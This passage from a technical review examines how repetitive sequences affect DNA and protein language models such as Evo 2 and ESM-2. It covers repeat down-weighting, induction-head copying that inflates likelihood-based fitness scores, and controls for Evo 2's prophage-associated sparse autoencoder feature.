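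These figures come from fully trained models, so they don't show that models learn repeats first. That is a reasonable guess, since repeats allow the largest reduction in loss per letter and account for the most letters, but testing it would require measuring perplexity at many points during training.

### Repeats in the token vocabulary

Repeats can influence a model before training, through its tokens. Some DNA models use *byte-pair encoding*, which starts with the letters A, C, G and T and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. The longest frequent strings in DNA tend to come from repeats, so pieces of repeats can become tokens, much as common words and word fragments do in English.

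In *When Repeats Drive the Vocabulary*, Popova, Chelombitko and Komissarov (2025) built a separate vocabulary of 512,000 tokens for each of nine complete primate genomes, three of them human. Complete genomes include the long arrays of tandem repeats that older assemblies left out. Only 11,569 tokens, or 0.6% of all distinct tokens, occurred in all nine vocabularies, and 991,854 occurred in just one. Most pairs of human and ape vocabularies had a Jaccard distance above 0.9, meaning they shared less than a tenth of their combined tokens. A family tree based on these distances did not match the known relationships among primates.

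Popova and colleagues attribute the mismatch to repeats that differ between species. That is plausible, but the merging procedure may also contribute. The two orangutan species are close relatives, yet their vocabularies differ from the eighth entry on, where one has AG and the other CA. Each merge changes the counts that determine later merges, so when two pairs have nearly equal counts, similar genomes could end up with different vocabularies. Rebuilding the vocabularies after removing repeats would separate the two explanations.

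Evo 2 avoids this problem by processing DNA one letter at a time. Its developers still had to decide how much repetitive DNA to train on and how much weight to give it.

### Removing duplicate genomes

In the preprint version of *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues began with 16,704 genomes of *eukaryotes* (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi), totaling about 10.7 trillion letters. They compared every pair with Mash, a program that uses small samples of short sequences from two genomes to estimate how different they are. They linked any two genomes with an estimated difference below 1%, then kept one genome from each linked group. Further filtering, which included removing annotated centromeres (regions rich in tandem repeats), left 15,032 genomes and 6.98 trillion letters.

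This prevents a heavily sequenced species from being counted many times, but it doesn't remove repeated sequences within a genome. The chosen human genome keeps its million Alu elements, and every monkey or ape genome that differs enough to stay in the dataset adds its own.

### Training near genes

Another remedy is to train mainly on DNA near genes. PlantCaduceus, a model trained on 16 plant genomes, uses windows of 1,000 base pairs around annotated genes. In *Decoding nature's grammar with DNA language models*, a commentary on the model, Morrell and Pakhomov (2025) explain that abundant copies of transposable elements could otherwise dominate training and bias the model's predictions towards their letter composition.

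Evo 2's windows extend 5,000 letters on either side of each exon. They made up 35% of the data in pretraining, the first and longest phase of training. Brixi and colleagues added whole eukaryotic genomes only in the later phase, when they lengthened the sequences the model could read. The windows reduce the share of repeats but can't eliminate them, because human introns contain many Alu elements.

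To test this choice, the team compared a 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 model with one of the same size trained on whole eukaryotic genomes instead of gene windows. They tested how well each model distinguished harmful mutations from harmless ones without any training on that task. The table gives the AUROC scores.

| Mutations | Whole genomes | Gene windows |
|---|---|---|
| BRCA1, a breast cancer gene | 0.793 | 0.891 |
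| Single-letter changes in ClinVar, a database of human disease mutations | 0.933 | 0.957 |
| ClinVar, single-letter changes in coding sequence only | 0.851 | 0.829 |
| SpliceVarDB, mutations that may disrupt splicing | 0.791 | 0.826 |

The gains came mostly from non-coding mutations, although the gene-window model was trained on less non-coding DNA. Its score on non-coding BRCA1 mutations, for example, rose from 0.867 to 0.962. But the non-coding mutations in these databases tend to lie close to exons, where the windows are concentrated. On two tests with regulatory DNA, much of it far from genes, the gene-window model scored 0.97 and 0.63, and the other model scored 0.98 and 0.64. The two datasets also differed in other ways, such as the share of bacterial DNA, so the windows may not explain all of the gains.

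### Evo 2's weighted loss

The third remedy keeps repeats in the training data but makes errors on them count less. Evo 2's loss is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{wCE}} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_t w_t\,\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(t)$$

$$w_t = \begin{cases} 0.1 & \text{if position } t \text{ is in a repeat} \\ 1.0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$Z = 0.1\,N_{\text{repeat}} + N_{\text{non-repeat}}$$

The cross-entropy $\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(t)$ is the negative natural log of the probability the model gives to the correct letter at position $t$. $N_{\text{repeat}}$ and $N_{\text{non-repeat}}$ count the repeat and non-repeat positions in a batch. Dividing by $Z$, the sum of the weights, turns the loss into a weighted average, so a batch with many repeats doesn't have an artificially small loss.

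For a sequence of 1,000 letters, half of them in repeats, $Z = 0.1 \times 500 + 500 = 550$. Repeats account for 50 of the 550 units of weight, or about 9%, down from 50%. If the model's average error is the same in both halves, repeats also contribute about 9% of the loss. In a genome with 85% repeats, like that of maize, the same weighting gives repeats $85/(85+150)$, or about 36%, of the total weight.

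Even in the human genome, the largest repeat families keep a lot of influence after weighting. At a weight of 0.1, a million copies count as much as 100,000 unique sequences of the same length. Alu fills about a tenth of the genome, so after weighting it counts as much as 1% of the genome would at full weight. Coding exons make up only 1–2% of the genome, so in training on the whole genome, Alu would still have 50–100% as much influence as all human coding exons combined.

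If every letter in a batch were in a repeat, the factor of 0.1 would appear in both the sum and the normalizer $Z$ and cancel out, so the repeats would count in full. This matters little for Evo 2, whose batches contain millions of letters from many sources. It could matter for someone who used the same formula with small batches from a repetitive genome.

The weighting applies only to data with repeat annotations, which means the windows and whole genomes of eukaryotes. Repeats elsewhere in the training data, such as those in bacteria, keep their full weight.

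Brixi and colleagues tested the weighting on two smaller models, with 550 million parameters each, that differed only in how they treated repeats. After 40,000 training steps, the weighted model had an AUROC of 0.73 on ClinVar mutations, compared with 0.63 for the unweighted model. The team stopped training the unweighted model because it had not improved since step 30,000. The weighted model kept improving and reached 0.82 at step 100,000.

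This is good evidence that repeats can hurt a model's performance, but it may overstate the benefit for Evo 2. The test data contained a high share of whole eukaryotic genomes, and therefore more repeats than Evo 2's pretraining data, where gene windows had already removed many of them. The comparison also used only one model of each kind. And since ClinVar consists largely of mutations in and near genes, the result doesn't show whether the weighted model became better or worse at modeling repeats.

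Giving repeats a lower weight and using gene windows both go back to the GPN family of DNA models. Brixi and colleagues cite the first GPN, which Benegas, Batra and Song published in 2023, as an inspiration for focusing on DNA around genes. They cite its successor, GPN-MSA, for the finding that the lower weight improves predictions and makes a model's probabilities more comparable between repeats and other DNA.

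### Repeats in lower case

Brixi and colleagues also gave Evo 2 the repeat annotations directly, by putting repeats in lower case for the first 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. This was meant to help the model learn separate representations for scattered repeats. The prediction targets were always upper case, so the model could use the marking but never had to predict it. After the first 3 trillion tokens, all input was in upper case.

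Goodfire and the Evo 2 team used their SAE to study the 7-billion-parameter model, which was pretrained on only 2.1 trillion tokens. If it followed the same schedule, repeats were in lower case throughout its pretraining. The version they studied was then trained on about 200 billion more tokens in upper case, roughly 9% of its training up to that point.

A "repeat" feature in this model could therefore partly encode RepeatMasker's conventions. While the input marked repeats in lower case, a single letter was enough to identify a marked repeat. When the marking disappeared, the model could have kept its predictions accurate by inferring from the sequence where the marking would have been. A feature that did this would fire on real repeats and score well against a repeat database, especially one made with the same program. But it might also start and stop where RepeatMasker does, and miss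 families absent from the library.

This is a hypothesis, and there is a simpler alternative. GeneZip had no repeat labels, yet it spent fewer tokens on repeats than on other DNA, covering 2.67 times as many letters per token in human SINEs. A model can clearly pick out some repeats from the sequence alone. Several tests could show whether Evo 2 also learned the convention:

- Give the model the same unique, non-repetitive sequence in upper case and then in lower case. If the repeat feature turns on in lower case, it responds to the marking.
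- Find places where two annotation programs, or two versions of the library, disagree about what counts as a repeat. A feature that sides with the version used in training, even where the sequence gives no reason to, probably follows the annotation.
- Check the feature on repeat families that researchers discovered after the training genomes were marked. A feature for repetition in general should fire on them too.
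- Train two small models, one with lower-case repeats and one entirely in upper case, and compare their features.

The first test is easy to run, but a negative result would be inconclusive, because the model may have stopped using lower case while keeping the boundaries it learned from that signal. Training two models takes more work but would give the clearest answer, especially if the experimenter deliberately mislabelled a few repeat families for one of them. If a feature reproduced those mistakes on upper-case input, the model could only have learned them from the annotation.

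### Repeats as biology

All these remedies treat repeats mainly as a nuisance, but some repeats have important functions. Transposable elements can carry binding sites for *transcription factors*, the proteins that turn genes on and off, and some of these elements now help control nearby genes. A model that gives repeats a tenth of the normal weight may learn less about these functional elements. Morrell and Pakhomov leave open how best to handle transposable elements, and whether natural selection on mutations in them is strong enough for predictions there to matter.

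Borzoi, which predicts gene activity and the chemical state of DNA from its sequence, provides evidence that repeats can be useful to a model. *Learning monosemantic features in multitask DNA regulatory sequence models* trained TopK SAEs on Borzoi's early layers and found features for transposable elements and for the binding sites of transcription factors and RNA-binding proteins. Borzoi is trained to predict laboratory measurements rather than the next letter of DNA, so its training does not reward learning a repeat merely because the sequence is easy to continue. Its transposable-element features presumably help it predict the measurements.

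Some of these features may not reflect gene regulation. Laboratories measure gene activity by sequencing short fragments and matching them to a genome, and a fragment from a repeat may match thousands of places equally well. Measurements in repeats can therefore be systematically too low or too high, and a model could learn to recognise a transposable element to predict that error. Comparing the features' effects on young elements, which have many identical copies, with their effects on older ones, which have enough mutations to be matched uniquely, would help to show whether the features reflect regulation or measurement error.

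### Weak results on gene regulation

If a DNA model uses much of its capacity on repeats, it may learn little about the rarer sequences that control genes. Several evaluations have found this weakness, but none shows that repeats cause it.

In *Evaluating the representational power of pre-trained DNA language models for regulatory genomics*, Tang, Somia and colleagues (2025) used small networks to predict laboratory results from the internal activations of four pretrained models. They compared these with the same kind of network given plain DNA letters. When the task was to predict how strongly a stretch of 230 letters activates a gene in two types of human cell, plain letters generally gave better predictions than the pretrained activations. The exception was a version of GPN that the team had trained on human DNA. GPN also has a different architecture from the other models, so this result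 is weak evidence that its way of handling repeats helps.

The second task was to predict where ten proteins, most of them transcription factors, bind to DNA. Plain letters again did slightly better than three of the four models. Tang and colleagues also tested the single vector that one model, Nucleotide Transformer, produces to summarize a sequence. A network using only the frequencies of two-letter combinations did about as well as one using this vector, except for the protein CTCF. The vector therefore seemed to contain little about binding sites beyond the DNA's general composition.

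Liang, Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Canonical self-supervised pretraining paradigm constrains the capacity of genomic language models*. The 11 models they tested had only a limited advantage over a random baseline. They attribute this to the training objective, because cells in the same body have nearly identical DNA but use different genes, and a model given only DNA has no information about cell type.

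Rochkoulets, Vrček and Šikić (2026), in *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics*, suggest a more basic reason, which is that most DNA is hard to predict. They trained five models on English text and ten on plant genomes, all with the same architecture and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. If a model considered every token equally likely, its uncertainty would be 12 bits. On average, the text models' predictions had less than 2 bits of uncertainty, while the DNA models' had about 9 with byte-pair tokens and more than 11 with fixed six-letter tokens.

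The DNA models also differed more from one another. Two text models that differed only in their random starting weights had the same nearest neighbour for a token 75% of the time, compared with about 40% for DNA models. Interpreting features from a single DNA model is therefore risky, because another training run might organise the tokens differently. The models had only 90 million parameters, so larger ones may be more consistent.

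Later models have improved on some of these results. Zhao and colleagues compared several of them after extra training on each task in DNALongBench, a set of tasks that require long stretches of DNA. The expert models in the table are networks built specifically for each task.

| Task and measure | Expert model | Best DNA model | GeneZip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations that change gene activity (AUROC) | 0.681 | 0.840 (JanusDNA) | 0.817 |
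| Which gene an enhancer controls (AUPRC) | 0.407 | 0.440 (NTv3) | 0.375 |
| Where cells start reading genes (correlation) | 0.733 | 0.336 (GeneZip) | 0.336 |

*Enhancers* are stretches of DNA that raise the activity of a gene, often from far away. AUPRC is a score that is high when a model finds rare positives with few false alarms. DNA models now beat the expert model on the first two tasks but remain far behind on the third, where a 1-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 had a correlation of about zero. Because of the extra training, these scores don't show how much the models had learned about regulation beforehand. Fine-tuning also raised the older models in Tang and colleagues' study to the level of a good network trained from scratch.

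Which DNA a model emphasises still makes a large difference to its performance. GeneZip normally gives the most detail to genes and to promoters, the regions where cells start reading genes. When Zhao and colleagues trained a version that gave more detail to other non-coding DNA, its score on the enhancer task rose from 0.375 to 0.505, the highest of any model they tested. But its score for predicting which parts of a chromosome touch each other fell from 0.133 to 0.101.

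## Copying of repeated sequence mistaken for biological fitness

Repeats in the input can also distort the output of a trained model. The model can assign a very high probability to a sequence just by copying one part of it from another, and biologists often treat high probability as a sign that the sequence works in a living organism.

### Why likelihood serves as a measure of fitness

*Fitness* here covers a protein's activity, binding and stability, as well as the survival of the organism that carries it. Natural selection removes most sequences that work badly, so protein databases contain mainly working ones. A model trained on them should give harmful mutations a low probability. *Pseudo-perplexity in One Fell Swoop for Protein Fitness Estimation* (2024) summarises the usual finding that sequences closer to the patterns a model has learned tend to be fitter.

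For a model that reads from left to right, researchers can use the log-probabilities that make up perplexity. A *masked* model, such as ESM-2, predicts a hidden position from the letters on both sides. It has no exact likelihood for a whole sequence, so researchers hide one position at a time and add up the results, as *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (2026) does for several DNA models:

$$\mathrm{PLL}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \ln p(x_i \mid x_{\setminus i}), \qquad \text{pseudo-perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{\mathrm{PLL}(x)}{L}\right)$$

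Here $L$ is the length of the sequence and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the sequence with position $i$ hidden. As with ordinary perplexity, a value of 1 means complete certainty.

To score a mutation, researchers compare the mutant with the original, or *wild type*. A simple version for masked models uses only the mutated position:

$$\mathrm{LLR} = \ln p(\text{mutant letter} \mid x_{\setminus i}) - \ln p(\text{original letter} \mid x_{\setminus i})$$

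A log-likelihood ratio (LLR) near zero suggests a harmless mutation, and a strongly negative one suggests damage. Laboratories can check these scores with *deep mutational scanning*, which involves making many mutants of one protein and measuring how well each works. Brixi and colleagues found that Evo 2's likelihoods correlate with such measurements for bacterial and human proteins, although the model was not trained on the measurements. They found no correlation for proteins from viruses that infect humans. They had excluded such viruses from the training data, so the scores seem to work only where a model has learned from relevant sequences.

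High confidence in the original sequence can also make a model's scores poor predictors of fitness. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several models' predictions with 154 mutational scans. Predictions were best when a model gave the original amino acids a typical probability of about 0.3, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 3.3, and worse when the probability was higher or lower. In the human protein PTEN, about 20% of mutations are harmful, but the largest version of ESM-2 gave most mutations a strongly negative score. Its scores had a correlation below 0.3 with measured cell growth, compared with 0.55 for a version one-hundredth the size.

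### Doubling a protein

Hou and colleagues trace this overconfidence partly to model size and training data. *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness* (Kantroo, Wagner and Machta, 2025) reports that a repeat in the input can also cause it. Kantroo and colleagues used ESM-2 to score 76,361 protein domains, which are sections of a protein that typically fold as a unit. Many of the domains with the lowest pseudo-perplexity, between 1 and 1.5, contained repeated motifs.

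They then took 1,000 domains and appended a copy of each to itself. ESM-2's pseudo-perplexity fell to about 1. It did the same for random strings of amino acids, which have no evolutionary history and almost certainly no function. The effect in other models depended on their design:

| Model | Design | Effect of repeated input |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 (8 million and 650 million parameters) | Transformer, masked | Falls to about 1 |
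| ProGen2-M | Transformer, left to right | Falls sharply, but not to 1 |
| CARP | Convolutional, masked | Falls to about 1 if the repeated unit is shorter than about 70 amino acids; otherwise declines gradually as copies are added |
| LC-PLM | Mamba-based, masked | Declines gradually, even with 32 copies of a very short unit |
| RiNALMo (RNA) | Transformer, masked | Falls to about 1 |

A transformer can draw on any position in its input directly, while a convolution combines nearby positions, which may explain CARP's limit. ProGen2-M can't copy while it reads the first copy, because the second hasn't appeared yet. If the first copy has perplexity $P$ and the model predicts the second perfectly, the average over both is

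$$\exp\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\ln P + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 1\right) = \sqrt{P}$$

A sequence with a perplexity of 16 would therefore drop to 4 when doubled.

To check that ESM-2 was copying the answer from repeated sequence, Kantroo and colleagues hid the 13th amino acid of a short domain. Given only this domain, ESM-2 favoured three large, water-repelling amino acids, including the correct one, tryptophan. When a second copy of the domain was present, the model gave tryptophan almost all the probability. Hiding the matching position in the second copy made the model uncertain again, but hiding a different position there did not. When they changed the tryptophan in the second copy to lysine, a charged amino acid that fits badly at that position, ESM-2 predicted lysine with near certainty. The same pattern held across several thousand domains.

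The copies don't need to be identical or close together. ESM-2 still used the second copy when half its positions had changed, and it could match random segments of 10 amino acids across gaps of several hundred. In another test, two random sequences agreed only at every other position. ESM-2 gave a high probability to the amino acid at the corresponding position in the other sequence, even where the two differed. The sequences shared no unbroken stretches, so the model seems to align them as wholes.

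Results from RiNALMo show that training data influence which patterns a model can copy. RNA often folds into hairpins, in which one stretch pairs with a later stretch that is its *reverse complement*, the same sequence backwards with each letter replaced by its pairing partner. Adding a reverse complement to random RNA removed the larger RiNALMo model's uncertainty and reduced the smaller one's. Adding a sequence that was only reversed, or only complemented, had neither effect. Those patterns have no role in folding, so they would have been far less common in the training data.

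### What happens to fitness predictions

Doubling a nonsense sequence makes it look extremely fit when fitness is measured by perplexity. Scores for individual mutations also become unreliable. For example, if a model gives the original amino acid a probability of 0.30 and a harmless substitute 0.15, the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) is $\ln(0.15/0.30) \approx -0.7$, close to neutral. If adding a second copy of the sequence raises the original's probability to 0.999 and lowers the substitute's to 0.00005, the LLR falls to about −9.9, and the harmless substitution looks highly damaging. In a protein whose copies have diverged, the model could also give higher scores to mutations that make the copies more alike, whatever their effect on function.

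Repetition also degraded ESM-2's internal representation of each amino acid. Kantroo and colleagues trained small networks to recover ESM-2's predictions for a single protein from these representations. The networks did worse as the number of copies of the protein in the input increased, and did better when random sequence of the same length replaced the extra copies. This suggests that repetition could also affect features found by an SAE, although the study did not train one.

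Kantroo and colleagues did not compare their scores with mutational scans of naturally repetitive proteins, so the size of the error in practice is unknown. They also did not test a remedy, but their masking experiment suggests hiding the matching position in every other copy before scoring a mutation. This requires finding all the copies, and a simple search for exact repeats could miss some because ESM-2 can match sequences that share no unbroken stretch.

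Another approach changes the model's activations instead of its input. In *Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied models that produce strings such as AGAGAG or AAAAAA when generating new proteins. They assembled proteins that differed in repetition but had similar predicted folding quality, derived a steering direction from the model's activations on them, and applied it during generation. This reduced repetition without lowering predicted folding quality. The method would not necessarily correct the model's score for a natural protein whose sequence naturally contains repeats.

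### The circuit that copies

In language models, *induction heads* do this kind of copying. They are attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one position to another. If the current token appeared earlier, an induction head finds the token that followed it and makes the model more likely to predict that token next. The standard test uses a random sequence repeated once, so a model can predict the second half only by copying. With this test, *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) found 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary text models with 1.7 billion parameters. Models with a separate copying module copied better but had only four induction heads, so the number of heads is a poor guide to how much a model copies.

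Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, looked for the equivalent in two masked protein models, ESM-3 and ESM-C. They hid one amino acid in a repeat and had each model predict it. When the copies were identical, both models were right at least 99% of the time, in random and natural proteins. When natural copies differed by substitutions, accuracy was about 79% at hidden positions chosen to be next to a difference.

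To find the *circuit*, meaning the components responsible, the team paired each sequence with a corrupted version. They replaced every amino acid in the other copy with its most likely substitute according to BLOSUM62, a standard table of how readily amino acids replace one another in evolution. Next, they estimated how much the probability of the correct answer would change if each component took the value it had on the corrupted sequence. They kept the components with the largest effects, set all the others to their corrupted values, and measured how much of the model's performance remained:

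$$F(c) = \frac{\bar{L}(\text{circuit } c) - \bar{L}(\text{corrupted})}{\bar{L}(\text{full model}) - \bar{L}(\text{corrupted})}$$

Here $\bar{L}$ is the average log-probability of the correct amino acid. If it is −0.1 for the full model and −3.1 for the corrupted input, a circuit that reaches −0.55 has a *faithfulness* of $2.55/3.0 = 0.85$.

The team treated 85% as sufficient. In ESM-3, reaching that level took about 14% of the attention heads and MLPs (the layers of neurons that process each position separately) for identical repeats and about 17% for approximate ones. In ESM-C, it took about 25% for both. The circuit for approximate repeats also handled identical ones, but the reverse was not true, which suggests that approximate repeats require some extra processing.

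In ESM-3, the process has roughly three stages:

1. In the early layers, some heads collect information from positions a fixed distance away, while neurons register the identity and chemical properties of nearby amino acids. One neuron, for example, fires strongly on both isoleucine and valine, which often replace each other in evolution. Together, these components help the model match copies that are no longer identical.
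2. In the middle layers, induction heads link the hidden position to its counterpart in the other copy and raise the probability of the amino acid there. Because a masked model sees both sides of the gap, they attend to the matching position itself, which may come earlier or later in the sequence.
3. In the final layers, neurons adjust the probabilities before the model gives its answer.

Of the 149 attention heads that the search consistently selected, only seven were in the induction group. Some neurons fire mainly inside repeats but often lower the probability of the correct amino acid. A researcher might reasonably label them "repeat neurons", which correctly describes when they fire, but the label would mislead anyone who took it to mean that they do the copying.

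This account covers only part of the models' behaviour, because Pomerants and colleagues analysed only cases that the models got right, with exactly two copies and substitutions at no more than half the positions. Many natural proteins have more copies, or repeats that are visible only in their three-dimensional structure. When copies also differed by inserted or deleted amino acids, accuracy fell below 50%, and the team left those cases out of the circuit analysis. ESM-3 was also less accurate on short repeats. With substitutions at 25–50% of positions, it was right 45% of the time for repeats of up to 10 amino acids and 96% of the time for repeats of 26 or more. The circuit probably explains Kantroo and colleagues' results too, since ESM-2 has a similar design, but Pomerants and colleagues did not test that model.

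### Copying in DNA models

Evo 2 can also use an earlier copy of a sequence, over much longer distances. Brixi and colleagues hid a random "needle" of 100 letters in random DNA ranging from 512 to 1,048,576 letters long, then repeated the needle at the end. They mutated each letter of the hidden needle and measured the change in Evo 2's predictions at the matching position in the final copy:

$$r = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=0}^{99} C[a_{\text{needle}} + i,\; a_{\text{query}} + i]$$

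$C[j,k]$ is the size of the change in the model's raw scores at position $k$ after a mutation at position $j$, and the two $a$ terms mark where each copy starts. The team counted $r \geq 0.8$ as successful retrieval, a threshold they chose by inspecting examples. Evo 2 met it with inputs of a million letters. This shows that a distant copy influences Evo 2's predictions, but because the DNA was random, it doesn't show that the model uses distant biological signals, such as an enhancer far from its gene. The score also doesn't measure whether the predictions are correct, only how much they change.

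Evo 2 can infer some rules from examples in its prompt as well as copy sequence. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) wrote strings of eight binary digits as DNA, with one random letter for 0 and another for 1. Each prompt gave examples of a hidden rule, such as reversing the string or flipping every digit, followed by a new string to transform. Across 100 rules, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples. With 128 examples, it exceeded 40% for the two larger versions of Evo 2.

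Some of these rules have the same output for every input, so a model could succeed by repeating a common answer. A follow-up paper, *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities* (Breslow, Han and colleagues, 2026), controlled for this by shuffling the outputs among the examples. With 64 examples, the largest Evo 2 model scored 33.2% with correct pairs and 15.2% with shuffled ones. With 48 examples, the protein model ProGen2 scored 26.4% and 16.5%. Both models must have used the relation between input and output. Neither study identified the components responsible.

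Inexact repeats may also distort fitness scores. Evo 2's developers score a mutation within a window of 8,192 letters, and a stretch of human DNA that long contains two or three Alu elements on average. The model could predict one element from another in the window, from what it learned about Alu in training, or both. Evo 2 was trained with less weight on repeats and still passed the needle test, so reducing their weight does not rule out copying. One could test for copying directly by changing the matching letter in the other element and checking whether the mutation's score changes. A feature that fires inside CRISPR arrays could also be detecting repetition, since bacteria build these arrays from near-identical repeats.

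### Why a matching copy is weak evidence of fitness

Pomerants and colleagues' account of the circuit can be correct and the circuit's output can still mislead a biologist. The induction heads change the model's predictions, as the collagen features in ESM-2 do, but this does not show that a likely amino acid is beneficial. Whether it is beneficial depends on why the two copies of the repeated sequence match.

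When a position is the same in both copies of a repeated sequence, selection may have preserved it over a long time, or the duplication may be too recent for many mutations to have occurred. In Kantroo and colleagues' experiment, the second copy had no evolutionary history, yet ESM-2's predictions became almost completely certain. Differences between copies are also ambiguous. Pomerants and colleagues explain that one copy can keep the original function while the other is free to change, so a difference may be harmless or part of a new function.

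The other copy can still contain useful information in a natural protein, because it shows one set of changes that evolution has tolerated. Researchers could measure how useful it is by taking repetitive proteins that have mutational scans and scoring every mutation twice, once with the matching positions visible and once with them hidden. If hiding them improved agreement with the laboratory results, copying would be making the predictions worse, whereas reduced agreement would mean that hiding them removes real evidence about fitness along with the false confidence.

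## Evo 2's prophage feature and the test against memorization

A CRISPR array, part of the immune system of many bacteria, consists of near-identical repeats separated by short pieces of viral DNA, so it is useful for testing whether a feature detects repetition or something more biological. Brixi and colleagues found a feature in Evo 2 that fires on these pieces and on viral genomes embedded in bacterial DNA. They concluded that the model associates the two and has not simply memorized viral sequence. Their experiments support part of this conclusion but also suggest that inside an array the feature depends mostly on the repeats.

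### Viral DNA in bacterial genomes

A *phage* is a virus that infects bacteria. Some phages insert their DNA into the bacterium's genome, and the cell copies it along with its own DNA whenever it divides. The inserted DNA is a *prophage*. Prophages lose genes and collect mutations over time. A prophage that can no longer produce viruses is *cryptic*.

CRISPR arrays record past infections. When a phage attacks, the cell can store a short piece of the phage's DNA in the array as a *spacer*. If the same phage returns, the cell uses the spacer to recognise and cut the phage's DNA. The *direct repeats* between the spacers are the bacterium's own DNA. Spacers and repeats are both usually a few dozen letters long.

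### How the team found the feature

The SAE takes its input from layer 26 of the 32 layers in the 7-billion-parameter model. Goodfire tried several layers and chose this one because its features looked most interesting on first inspection. The training set contained 1 billion activations, half from eukaryotes and half from *prokaryotes* (bacteria and archaea), so that the SAE could learn both shared and group-specific features. The prokaryotic DNA came from 2,752 complete genomes, and the eukaryotic DNA from gene-rich regions of 16 species.

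Reading a feature's strongest examples doesn't work well for DNA because, as Mukherjee points out in *contrastive feature search*, even experienced biologists can't interpret a string of letters without annotations. Brixi and colleagues therefore used contrastive search. They took 100,000-letter stretches centred on prophages that the program geNomad had marked in 100 randomly chosen genomes, and compared activations inside the prophages with those in the surrounding bacterial DNA. Feature 19,746 (f/19746) had the largest average difference.

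The team then compared the feature's average activation in prophages with its average in bacterial stretches of the same length, apparently in the same 100 genomes. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026), which applies the same SAE to DNA of biosecurity interest, also uses one dataset both to select its features and to display them. It calls these features "descriptive candidate associations rather than independently validated features".

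f/19746 later detected prophages in an independent collection of genomes, so luck can't fully explain the feature. A bigger problem is that prophages differ from their hosts in many ways at once. Existing detection programs use differences in GC content, gene density, gene length and how often neighbouring genes switch strands, according to *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for prophage detection (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026). Contrastive search could have selected a feature that responds to any of these. Such a feature would reflect a real property of prophages, but it would also fire on bacterial DNA that shares the property.

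### Where the feature fires

In the laboratory strain *E. coli* K12, f/19746 fires on annotated prophages, including the cryptic prophage CPZ-55. The whole-genome plot looks somewhat cleaner than the raw data because the team set isolated activations to zero. The feature also fires on the spacers of a CRISPR array and on the DNA just after the last repeat.

The supplementary figures show three regions where the feature fired strongly although geNomad had not marked a prophage. These regions contain genes often found in prophages, such as integrases, which insert DNA into a genome, and invertases, which flip stretches of it. The team takes this as a sign that the feature could help improve genome annotation. But other kinds of mobile DNA also carry integrases, so the feature may respond to mobile DNA more generally.

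### Scrambling the CRISPR array

The DNA after the last repeat isn't a spacer, so the team wondered whether Evo 2 had learned to associate phage DNA with the position after any CRISPR repeat, or had memorized phage sequences. To find out, they edited the *E. coli* array in three ways. The table compares the results with those expected if the feature responded to viral sequence, or if it followed the array's layout of repeats and gaps.

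| Repeats | Spacers | Expected if it recognises viral sequence | Expected if it follows the layout | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Natural | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Natural | Each scrambled separately | Silent | Fires | Fires |
| The same scrambled sequence every time | Natural | Fires | Fires once the pattern is clear | Silent on the first two spacers only |
| A different scrambled sequence each time | Natural | Fires | Silent | Pattern disappears |

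Scrambling a spacer destroys its match to a phage, yet the feature fired just as before. This is strong evidence that the feature does not depend on recognizing those particular spacers. The edits to the repeats are at least as informative. When every repeat was different, the feature's usual pattern disappeared, even though the natural spacers, with all their viral DNA, were still in place.

The feature's behaviour suggests that, within an array, it responds to the layout and not to the viral origin of the spacers, though Brixi and colleagues do not draw this inference. Evo 2 reads from left to right, so by the third spacer it has processed three copies of the artificial repeat at regular intervals, which is apparently enough to establish the pattern. In the natural array, the feature fires from the first spacer, after a single repeat, so the model probably learned that repeat in training.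 Training would have rewarded learning such repeats, since the reduced weight for repeats did not apply to bacterial DNA.

The team's interpretation could still be partly right. Evo 2 might use the layout to recognise a CRISPR array and then represent each gap as a place where phage DNA belongs. The same feature fires on prophages, which have no such layout, and this supports the team's interpretation. But the SAE might instead have merged two unrelated signals into one feature. The last row of the table is evidence against the simpler idea that the feature marks any unpredictable DNA, because almost everything there is unpredictable and the usual pattern is gone.

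None of these edits changed a prophage. Evo 2's training data included bacterial and phage genomes, so the feature may fire on *E. coli*'s prophages partly because the model was trained on them or on close relatives. The scrambled spacers can't rule this out. They also don't show whether Evo 2 can reproduce training sequences letter for letter, which the later section on memorization addresses. The edits cover only one array in one species.

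The published version of the paper words its general claim about features more cautiously than the 2025 preprint. According to the preprint's abstract, Evo 2 "autonomously learns a breadth of biological features". In the abstract of the *Nature* version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, the model "learns representations associated with biological features". Both abstracts list prophage regions among the examples. "Associated with" better describes the evidence for f/19746, which shows where the feature fires but not what makes it fire on a prophage.

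### Controls that would separate the explanations

The experiment with artificial repeats already provides one important control. Several others would help:

- **Move the spacers out of the array.** Insert natural spacers into ordinary bacterial genes, without any repeats. The last edit in the table comes close, but there the spacers had random sequence around them. A few dozen letters may also be too short to identify as viral, so the test should include longer pieces of the same phages.
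- **Replace both parts of the array.** Combine artificial repeats with scrambled spacers, so that no natural sequence remains. If the feature still fires from the third spacer on, the layout is sufficient.
- **Change the spacing.** Put several hundred letters between the repeats, far more than in a typical CRISPR array. A feature that still fires probably detects repetition in general, while one that stops may have learned the proportions of real arrays.
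- **Shuffle the prophages.** Rearrange their letters while keeping the frequencies of short strings the same. This destroys the genes but preserves much of the composition, so continued firing would point to composition.
- **Rewrite the prophage genes.** Many amino acids have several three-letter codes, so an experimenter can change much of the DNA without changing the proteins. A feature that depends on memorized DNA should weaken more than one that depends on the proteins.

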